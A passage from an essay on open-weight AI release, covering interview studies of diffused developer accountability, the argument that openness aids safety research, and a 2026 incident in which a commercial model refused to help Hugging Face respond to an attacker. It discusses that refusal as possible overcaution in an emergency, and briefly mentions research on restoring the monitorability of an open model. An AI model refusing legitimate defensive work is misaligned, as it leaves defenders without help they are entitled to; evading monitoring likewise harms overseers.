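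They did accept responsibility for what they could control, such as how the software worked and what behaviour they tolerated in the project's own forums. This distinction matters for training constraints because a developer may want to remove hazardous knowledge if they see it as a flaw in the model, but will see no duty to do so if they see it as a user's choice.

A second study suggests that this attitude extends beyond hobbyists. In *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many thought that preventing harm was the job of whoever worked on the system before or after them. For example, someone who fine-tunes a model can blame the company that pretrained it, and that company can blame the person who deployed it.

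These samples are small, and interviewees may give the most flattering explanation for what they do. The belief that someone else would have built it anyway is also partly a factual claim, and in the all-or-nothing game it can be a good reason to abstain. This reason is weakest for the few organisations that can pretrain a leading model, since nobody else could easily replace their work.

### The case that openness makes AI safer

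Many open-weight developers believe that publishing a model itself contributes to safety. Outsiders can check the developer's claims, repeat its experiments and study the model's internal workings. Much of the research on making safety training less burdensome depended on published models. Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax on open reasoning models, and Anwar and colleagues used gpt-oss to test whether they could restore monitorability. A closed lab could have done the same work, but others would have had to trust its results.

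Defenders also benefit when they can run a model without asking permission. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that when an attacker broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to respond after a commercial model had refused to help. The case makes it harder to judge a model by its refusals. CAISI had criticised GLM-5.2 that month for helping with exploit development, but a model that refuses such work may be less useful in an emergency.

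The main reply is that attackers get the same model, without the monitoring that a closed provider can add. Import AI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models were catching up with closed ones in cyber skills, and warned that defenders had only a short time to prepare. Whether openness helps overall may depend on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws a new model finds. A large company might do so within days, but a hospital with old equipment might take years.

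Openness is a much weaker argument against removing detailed knowledge of biological weapons than against removing hacking skills. A model without that weapons knowledge is still useful for nearly all research, and outsiders can inspect it just as closely. Publishing the weights even makes the constraint easier to check, since anyone can test the model for that knowledge. Defenders, however, need hacking skills too. A staged release like Z.ai's gives them a two-week head start, but that is very little time to fix vulnerable software worldwide.
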